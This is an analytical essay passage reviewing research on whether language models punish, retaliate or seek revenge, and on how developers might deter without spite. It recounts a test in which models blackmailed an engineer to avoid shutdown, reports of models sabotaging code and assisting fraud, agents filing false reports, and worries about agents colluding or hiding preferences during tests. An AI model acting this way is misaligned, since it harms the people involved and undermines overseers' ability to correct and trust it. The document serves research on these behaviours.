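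## What experiments on language models show so far

A model that had copied people's desire for revenge without their restraint would probably punish too often, or keep punishing when punishment can achieve nothing. Researchers have begun to test language models with the games and questionnaires that psychologists use on people, and a few of these experiments concern punishment. Most record the model's choice, and some record its stated reason. Very few could reveal a stable preference, one that persists when the wording, the stakes or the character the model plays changes. A model can give a vengeful answer because the prompt told it to play an angry person, or because the experiment is famous and the model's training data included the result.

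### A fine for an unfair split

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, had models and people play the same game. Two players earned 30 points together, and one proposed a split, from an even 15:15 to 20:10 in his own favour, which the other had to accept. An onlooker with 10 points could then give up a number of points set by the computer, from 0 to 9, to cut the proposer's earnings to nothing. Each onlooker made 60 decisions, one for every combination of split and number of points, each about a new pair of players.

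The human onlookers were 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults with an average age of 24. Four models each played the onlooker 1,017 times, with a prompt that described one of the volunteers by age, gender and scores on five psychological questionnaires, including one on how much injustice upset them. People and models also rated how pleasant and intense their feelings were, once after seeing the split and again after deciding.

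The models punished far more often than people did. The odds ratio of 11.7 for o3-mini means that in a case where a person would punish half the time, the model would punish about 92% of the time. The last two columns show Liu and colleagues' estimates of how strongly the reported feelings and the price affected each decision. A positive number means that the factor made punishment more likely, and a negative number means that it made punishment less likely.

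| Who decided | Version released | Odds of punishing, relative to people | Influence of reported feelings | Influence of a higher price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 1 | 0.19 | −0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | January 2024 | 34.8 | 0.08 | +0.14 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 11.7 | 0.57 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | March 2025 | unclear | 0.44 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | May 2025 | 44.9 | 0.56 | −0.18 |

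The paper reports an odds ratio of 8.4 for DeepSeek-V3, but the coefficient printed beside it implies a ratio of about 90 million, which would mean that V3 punished almost every time.

People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as the price of punishing rose. The models usually accepted 15:15, punished heavily at 16:14 and punished about as often at every worse split. At 16:14 the proposer has only two points more than his partner, and cutting him to nothing leaves the partner 14 points ahead. Even at 20:10 the fine leaves the two players as far apart as before, so a wish for equality between them cannot explain the punishment. Envy doesn't explain it well either, because the proposer is also richer than the onlooker after an even split, which the models usually accepted.

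This looks like a rule that unfairness deserves punishment, which would fit a retributive motive. It would also fit a deterrent motive, since the fine was not hidden from the proposer, who might have treated his next partner better after being fined. The experiment did not include the hidden fines that separated these motives in Zurich.

In some runs, Liu and colleagues left out the questions about feelings. Asking the questions led people to punish more, and the effect was larger in every model except o3-mini, where it was about the same as in people. The researchers conclude that the models used emotion-like states to decide, and that the experiment rules out the possibility that the models were only repeating patterns from their training text. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues, and in human writing a person who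 has just called himself furious tends to act on that anger. Three of the models also gave happier ratings after punishing than after accepting, as people did. But writers have long described revenge as sweet, so a model could produce such ratings without feeling pleasure.

The prompts also invited role-play. When Liu and colleagues removed the descriptions of the volunteers, the models' ratings and choices became less like people's. The models may also have recalled earlier research, because the game is adapted from a well-known one that Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published in 2004. The sudden jump in punishment at 16:14 suggests that the models were not reproducing the human data, in which punishment rose gradually. They may have learned the headline finding, that people pay to punish unfairness, and applied it with too little attention to the price.

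The volunteers also paid very little to impose a fine, since a point was worth 0.01 yuan and the most expensive fine cost them little more than a US cent. The models paid nothing. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their working before they answer, responded more to the price than the other two. Liu and colleagues compare this to a child's development, but four models from two companies are too few to establish a trend.

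### Adding anger

In *Sparks of Rationality*, researchers introduced anger either by writing it into the prompt or by shifting the model's internal activity, as it ran, in a direction associated with anger. The model then read short cases, such as one about a used-car salesman who hid a defect that cost his customer $1,000 to repair. For each case, it rated on a five-point scale how strongly it agreed that the punishment should be severe.

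Models such as Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, gave the harsher punishments mentioned earlier when they reasoned before answering. The researchers did not test any people, but compared the result with published experiments in which angry volunteers became more punitive. Like the Princeton students' sentences, these ratings are judgements about a stranger and require no sacrifice. But the added anger did not change the salesman's offence or the chance that he would cheat again, so it should not have changed the punishments if the model had set them only for their effects.

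A model asked to be angry may only be acting angry. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model works out that a gamble is worth taking, then declines it because the user wants it to show fear. Altering the network directly makes acting a less likely explanation, but it is then unclear what the researchers have added. The same "anger" made Qwen3-4B recommend more help for people in financial trouble, whereas angry people usually recommend less. The researchers suspect they had mixed anger at a person with moral outrage.

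Models steered towards sadness or disgust refused more unfair offers in the ultimatum game, as people feeling those emotions do. The researchers note that the models may be recalling known results, since the game and the effects of emotion on it are probably well represented in training data.

They also tested whether the models' preferences were coherent, such as whether a model that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Models that reasoned first passed these tests more often than models that answered immediately, and adding emotion lowered the scores slightly. None of these tests involved punishment, but the wider experiments show that the layout of a question can create an apparent preference. One version of Olmo 3 seemed not to care whether it knew the odds of a gamble because it was mostly following the order in which the options appeared.

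### The same verdict for different reasons

*Law in Silico* (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B to simulate crime in several countries. Rates of theft, assault and prostitution fell as the simulated citizens were made to expect harsher punishment. This result reflects the model's knowledge of how potential offenders respond to punishment, but it doesn't show what the model would aim at as a judge.

The criminal sentences that models give are not much more informative. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested models for bias in sentencing, measuring sentences in months under Chinese criminal law. It found bias in Qwen2.5-72B on 11 of 25 labels concerning the substance of a case and 21 of 40 concerning procedure. It is difficult to infer what a model treats as deserved from a sentence that depends on features that should not affect it.

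A model that reaches the same verdict as people may still associate it with different motives. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a published story about a doctor who bills an insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague finds out and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had already rated the colleague's character and motives on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher collected ratings from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b, telling each model to answer as a German of a given age and gender.

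In the smaller group, people rated the colleague's character 1.23 points higher when he reported the fraud, and every model also rated it higher. But people did not see the report as a sign that he wanted to help others (−0.01), and they suspected him more of wanting to harm the doctor (+0.66). Every model rated him as more helpful, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. The change in their ratings of his wish to harm the doctor ranged from −0.38 to +0.49.

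A whistleblower who wants the cheat to suffer is taking a kind of revenge, and people attributed this motive to whistleblowers more than the models did. If training on human text had simply passed on people's readiness to see vengeance in others, the models should have attributed it as much as people did. Wu and Dreher leave the cause open. Later training may have led the models to judge motives more charitably, or the models may use rating scales differently. The experiment doesn't show whether the models have vengeful motives of their own, because they only judged characters in a story and nobody punished anyone.

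Asking a model to explain a punishment does not solve the problem. Wu and Dreher cite work from 2023 and 2025 on explanations that do not reflect the information that shaped a model's answer. Liu and colleagues compared the words people used to justify their decisions with those in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The model used more emotional words, and people used more words about fairness. The difference was modest, though, and a justification is a different kind of text from a model's working notes. In Zurich, people's ratings of their own retributive motives were unrelated to what they did, so there is little reason to trust a model's account more.

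### Retaliation between agents

Games with several rounds come closer to revenge than questionnaires do, because agents can respond to what others did to them. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares simulated players with people in a game where players contribute tokens and can punish one another. With punishment available, people contributed about 12 more tokens in the final round, while models of every size tested contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 fewer.

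The models punished the wrong players. Some people in such games also punish generous contributors, which may be retaliation for being punished themselves. But the models punished the most conspicuous contributor in the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to retaliate for. This looks more like a failure to understand the game than a desire for revenge. It also suggests that the strict enforcement Liu and colleagues found may not carry over to games in which a model must work out whom to punish, though the two experiments may have differed in other important ways.

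Another experiment appears to show both retaliation and forgiveness. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two players each chose a quantity, and a higher quantity reduced the other player's profit. In round 6 the researchers raised one player's quantity to 5.625, and the other agent chose 5. In round 7 they lowered it to 2.5, which they call an apology, and the other agent chose 3.75. The researchers describe the first response as punishment and the second as a return to cooperation.

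Their equations imply a profit of *x*(15 − *x* − *y*), where *x* is the agent's own quantity and *y* the other player's. The alleged punishment earned the agent 21.9, close to the maximum of 22.0. Choosing 3.75, as it did in the next round, would have earned it 21.1. An agent that cared only about profit would therefore have done almost the same thing. When the agent forgave, it earned 32.8 but could have earned 39.1 by choosing 6.25, so if it had any preference beyond its own profit, it was for cooperation.

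There is little evidence on whether models respond to the cues that calibrate revenge, such as observers and repeated play. The game Liu and colleagues used was anonymous and never repeated, and *Sparks of Rationality* leaves both cues to later work. *From Apology to Action* (2026) sets out a more direct test of acknowledgment than a lowered quantity. The test is a repeated prisoner's dilemma that separates an agent's decision to apologise from its willingness to pay compensation and from what both agents do next.

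### What stories about AI passed on

The best evidence that text can pass on a disposition concerns blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes tests of the company's Claude models. In one scenario, a model working as an assistant learns from emails that a man is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family of 2025, sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

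Kutasov and colleagues blame a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations with users and had not covered situations where the model could act by itself. They think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved the way an AI would in one, a pattern it had "most likely" learned from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

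They then trained models on new stories about AI systems that behaved well. The stories were not about blackmail, but these models misbehaved less in the tests than models given the same later training without the stories. In a larger experiment, training on a mixture of such stories and documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

This is good evidence that stories can change how a model acts in situations they do not describe. The evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail is weaker, because Kutasov and colleagues did not compare the model with one trained without science fiction. Good stories might reduce a bad tendency that came from somewhere else, such as thrillers about human blackmailers.

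Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant refused to misbehave in scenarios much like those used to test it. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. If models generalise better from reasons than from actions, fiction that dwells on an avenger's thoughts may influence them more than a bare record of who retaliated against whom, but nobody has tested this.

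The model used blackmail to avoid being shut down, not to take revenge. In a sample of its reasoning that Kutasov and colleagues print, the model notes that being shut down would end its ability to pursue its goal, and it chooses blackmail to prevent that. The threat is useful only while Kyle can still change his mind. The scenario was fictional, and the blackmail depended on the AI's name, which suggests that the tendency belonged partly to a character the model was playing. A model that can send real emails while playing such a character could still do harm.

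Anthropic has used these training methods on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, which never blackmailed anyone in the company's tests. Kutasov and colleagues caution that this does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report cases of frontier models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. None of these was retaliation for a wrong done to the model.

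### What would reveal a motive

A version of the Zurich experiment for models would give an agent a budget that it needs for its own task and let it spend some of it on hidden punishment. In some games a computer would make the unfair choice. Researchers should invent a new setting so that the model cannot recall a published result, and run the experiment with and without a described character.

Models are easier to test than people in one respect, because researchers can start a model afresh for every game and change a single word of the prompt. But a large number of runs can be misleading. Wu and Dreher point out that many answers from the same model are repeated samples from one system, not answers from many independent respondents. The 4,068 agents in Liu and colleagues' study, for example, ran on only four models.

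If an agent paid for hidden punishment only when told to play an angry man, that would show it can portray revenge. If it paid across many characters, wordings and prices, the simplest explanation would be that it prefers to make wrongdoers worse off, even if it learned that preference from characters in stories. The distinction matters mainly for predicting whether the behavior will persist when the prompt changes, as a stable preference should but a role may not.

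A small change would turn the blackmail scenario into a test of revenge. The shutdown would already be under way and impossible to stop, but the model would have time to send one last email. Exposing Kyle's affair would then neither save the model nor advance its goal. If models still exposed him, but less often when someone else had ordered the shutdown, self-preservation could not explain their behavior.

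## Whether an AI system can deter without wanting harm

A desire for revenge makes people's threats credible by changing what they want. AI developers may not need to build that desire into a system, because they can show other people the rules the system follows and make those rules hard to change.

### A published policy

A company could announce that its AI purchasing agent will spend 1 unit to make any supplier who cheats it lose 6. The announcement has the same weakness as a herder's oath of revenge, since once a supplier has cheated, the company saves 1 unit by not retaliating. For the threat to be credible, breaking the policy has to carry its own penalty.

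Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes how an AI company could make its promises to its own models believable. The company would log certain statements, publish quarterly reports on whether it had kept to the policy, and encourage staff to expose breaches. Similar records would let suppliers check whether a company carries out its threats. But a firm about to close could still bluff, because it wouldn't need suppliers to believe it next year.

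Developers could also build the commitment into the agent. Macé and colleagues mention "updateless" punishment policies, under which an agent does whatever it would have been best to commit to beforehand, even if doing so no longer benefits it. In the taking game, such an agent would retaliate and accept the extra loss, as an avenger does, but without wanting the thief to suffer. Thieves must still be able to recognise such an agent to be deterred by it, and Macé and colleagues think the policy may be difficult to train.

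### A commitment that others can check

Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and cheats otherwise. With Friedman and Singh's payoffs, two such programs earn 1 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program cheats and that player earns at most 0, so neither has a reason to change. The threat to cheat is believable because it is written in code that the other program can read.

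*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls these early constructions brittle because they depend on an exact match. One extra space in the code would make both programs cheat. Language models can interpret code more flexibly, and the best models in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such programs. But *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that the device fails if others cannot inspect all the code or if its owner can alter it afterwards. Nobody can read a large language model's intentions from its billions of numerical settings, so the punishment rule would have to be in a short, separate program that the model could not override.

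Smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, already work roughly like this. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes such software as more promising in the short term than legal contracts or public announcements. A supplier might deposit 6 units before trading, which the contract would pay to the buyer if the goods never arrived. The supplier would then lose 2 by cheating, and the buyer would give up nothing to punish him. But someone has to report whether the goods arrived, and the deposit would not deter a thief from another valley who had never signed the contract.

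Commitments also help people who want to do harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that they can enable extortion and brinkmanship, and can leave no way to de-escalate a crisis. A thief whose program steals no matter what the victim does reverses the taking game, because retaliating now only adds to the victim's losses. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) raises the worry that AI agents able to read each other's programs could cooperate against the people they work for.

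### Reputation

Reputation is a stronger substitute for anger for a company's AI system than for a herder, because the system may handle thousands of deals and a herder has only a few neighbours. If the system handles 10,000 deals a year, spending 1 on a punishment is worthwhile if the news lowers the chance of losing 4 to theft by more than 0.0025 percentage points in each deal. An agent that cared only about its future losses would then punish, provided other traders heard about it.

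*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of sustaining cooperation among six language models that were told to maximise their own points. It scored four games on a scale from 0, where everyone cheated, to 1, where everyone cooperated. Without any of these arrangements, the models averaged 0.07. They averaged 0.59 when the same models met repeatedly, but only 0.32 when partners changed every round and each could see the other's recent record. Adding the histories of earlier partners lowered that average to 0.23.

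In the games with changing partners, the models retaliated, cheating 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had cheated in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so a good reputation brought little reward. An offender that can open a new account under another name would also benefit, because the models would treat it as a partner with no record.

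This is some evidence that agents can punish without a desire for revenge, but the case is an easy one. In these games, agents punished a cheat by cheating him back, which usually earned more points anyway. In the taking game, the victim has to give something up in order to punish.

### Enforcement by a third party

When punishing others leaves the punisher worse off, each agent has a reason to leave it to the others. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models that contributed to a common pool could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports that traditional models in that study contributed 69% to 94% of the time or of their tokens, while reasoning models contributed 27% to 63% and explicitly reasoned their way to letting others pay. Models that calculate better may therefore need an outside enforcer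 more.

Tewolde and colleagues tested two versions of outside enforcement. A mediator that made moves for everyone who delegated to it raised the average score to 0.70, and contracts that attached payments to particular moves raised it to 0.80. The experimenters' software carried out both without error, so the scores measure enforcement that nobody could evade or corrupt.

Ye and Steinhardt's *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) examines what happens when agents try to corrupt enforcement. It simulates a social media market, competing chatbots and a shared fishery, with half the agents inclined to break the rules. Any agent could report another, and in the simplest version a report removed its target at once. Some of the bad agents had been trained on insecure code or bad medical advice, unrelated to these settings, yet they filed false reports against competitors. In the market and chatbot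 simulations, good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones.

In the fishery, by contrast, overfishing by one agent harmed all the rest, so even a selfish agent gained by reporting the real offenders, and the bad agents that had trained on unrelated material mostly did so. Where reports could be abused, Ye and Steinhardt did better by keeping a reliability score for each agent and lowering it more steeply with each false report. For the same success against bad agents, their best version wrongly removed half as many good agents as their simplest one. These results show that an enforcer can learn whom to punish, but not that the threat of removal improved anyone's conduct.

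An enforcer can also prevent further offences without relying on fear. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists sanctions such as lowering an agent's reward, cutting its access to tools or shared memory, and excluding it from the network. An agent without access cannot cheat, even if it doesn't mind losing access. Other researchers have proposed a fixed program that monitors a market and raises penalties step by step. Such a program cannot punish out of anger, but its decisions depend entirely on the signals it monitors.

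### Training a system to be less spiteful

None of these substitutes removes a desire for revenge that a system has already learned. Macé and colleagues propose changes to training for that purpose. Developers could filter the human demonstrations that a model imitates, or tell the people who produce them how to behave in disputes. They could select competing agents by their own total scores instead of by who finished ahead, and reward agents for benefiting others. They could also search for situations that provoke a system and penalise spiteful responses.

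They would also remove some games from training. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the more certain it is that one will drive straight on, the more reason the other has to swerve. An agent that does not mind a crash, because it wants the other driver hurt, may win more often. Games like this can select for spite even when developers reward each agent only for its own total payoff.

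Filtering demonstrations bears most directly on language models, since a commenter on the post by Macé and colleagues noted that these models had not, until then, been through a phase of competition between agents. But a filter can easily remove the wrong thing. In the invented record of 100 disputes, people retaliated 75 times, including 3 times in one-off disputes where it was probably pointless. If a developer deletes those 3 cases but the record still omits whether the parties would meet again, 72 retaliations remain in 97 disputes, and the system learns to retaliate 74% of the time, down from 75%. Deleting every retaliation would produce a system that never retaliates. The developer has to add whether the parties would meet again before the filter can do much good.

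### Whether less spite means worse deals

The main objection Macé and colleagues raise to their own proposals is that rivals may offer worse deals to a system that seems less spiteful. They expect the effect to be small, partly because rivals may not know what determines the system's preferences.

Suppose a rival has 10 units to divide with another system and will offer either 4 or 1. It keeps 6 if it offers 4, and 9 if it offers 1, unless the other system refuses and both get nothing. Offering 4 is better for the rival if it believes that more than a third of systems would refuse 1. If it believes that half would, and one developer quietly makes its system less spiteful, the rival will still offer 4. But if most developers make the change and the rival learns of it, it will offer every system 1.

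Rivals' ignorance therefore protects one developer well but an industry poorly. Even one developer may lose that protection, because a rival can rent a popular model and see how it responds to a thousand offers of 1. Removing spite may lead to worse deals if rivals can see it, but not if they can't, because spite they can't see never brought better deals. Removal is therefore least likely to do harm when a system picked up its spite by imitation, and most likely when training favoured the spite because it impressed rivals.

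Rivals may already have committed to a bargaining strategy. A rival committed to offering 1 whatever happens makes the same offer to both kinds of system, and the less spiteful one at least accepts it. But whoever designs the next rival can choose its strategy after seeing how systems have changed.

Macé and colleagues add that their changes would matter most if developers had failed to give an AI the goals they intended, in which case the system getting worse deals would not be serving people anyway. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, a plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives a reason to agree that the changes matter less in a well-aligned system, which would be inclined to remove an unwanted trait itself. But developers must choose the training before they know which kind of system it will produce. A purchasing agent that accepts bad terms also harms its customers today.

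*CoopEval* illustrates the danger of softness. GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games without any enforcement, and it scored −0.13 there, while the other models scored between 0.09 and 0.14. But GPT-4o was generous to cheats, which is different from having no wish to hurt them. A purchasing agent can refuse an offer of 1 because its instructions set a minimum of 4, and a rival who can verify those instructions has as much reason to offer 4 as if the agent were vengeful. The objection is strongest against developers who remove spite without replacing it.

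### Punishment that changes nothing

Taylor says researchers must distinguish excessive punishment from desirable deterrence. Hidden punishment, which Crockett and colleagues used in experiments with people, is one way to do this.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) provides a suitable game. Two players start with 100 points, and each can give the other 50, which the experimenters double. The model learns that it gave 50 and its partner gave nothing, leaving it with 50 points and the partner with 200. It can then spend 6 points to fine the partner 30. To hide the fine, researchers would tell the partner only a final total that could have arisen without a fine.

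Hiding a fine after it is imposed doesn't rule out deterrence, because cheats who know beforehand that the model fines people in secret still expect to lose money. The partner must therefore choose without knowing that fines exist, and later partners must not hear of them. The fine must also leave the partner worse off, because otherwise a model that wanted cheats to suffer would have no reason to pay for it.

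| Situation | Agent that cares only about its own points | Agent that keeps to a deterrent policy | Agent that wants cheats worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner will learn of the fine and play again | Pays if it expects to gain | Pays | Pays |
| Partner knew beforehand that cheats are fined, but will not play again | Does not pay | Pays | Pays |
| Nobody knew of the fine or will learn of it | Does not pay | Does not pay | Pays |
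| Same, but a computer chose for the partner | Does not pay | Does not pay | Does not pay |

A model that pays only in the first three situations, across many wordings, prices and characters, behaves as if it had a retributive preference. But it may instead be following a rule that cheats must be punished, without caring whether they suffer, or it may have misunderstood the game. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, models did pay to punish, but the punishment a model received in one round was almost uncorrelated with the punishment it gave in the next (correlations from −0.13 to +0.12). Researchers should therefore include partners who gave their 50 points, whom a model seeking revenge would have no reason to fine.

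The model may also not believe that the fine is secret. Forethought points out that people routinely lie to AI systems in tests, so a model could reasonably doubt what it reads. Its draft policy would reserve special markers for statements that the company promises are true. Researchers could use these markers to tell the model that the fine is secret, if it really was secret from the partner and everyone who might cheat later. But the researchers would still record the model's choice, and a model that expected them to publish it might pay to warn future cheats.

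Even if the model never pays for a pointless punishment in the tests, it may still want harm. A model that refused in all 300 runs of one version could still pay about 1% of the time, which would mean 10,000 pointless punishments in a million such disputes. It might pay if the fine were cheaper or the injury worse, or it might have recognised the test and hidden what it wanted. A model that never punishes anyone would also pass, so researchers need to check that it pays when a fine would deter. They also cannot yet reproduce the conflicts between powerful systems that worry Taylor most.

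Training a model on the test would make a pass harder to interpret, since the model could learn not to impose hidden fines without losing the preference. Taylor warns that a measurement becomes much less useful once developers train on it. Developers who penalise spiteful behaviour, as Macé and colleagues suggest, should therefore keep some hidden-punishment games out of training and use them only for testing.
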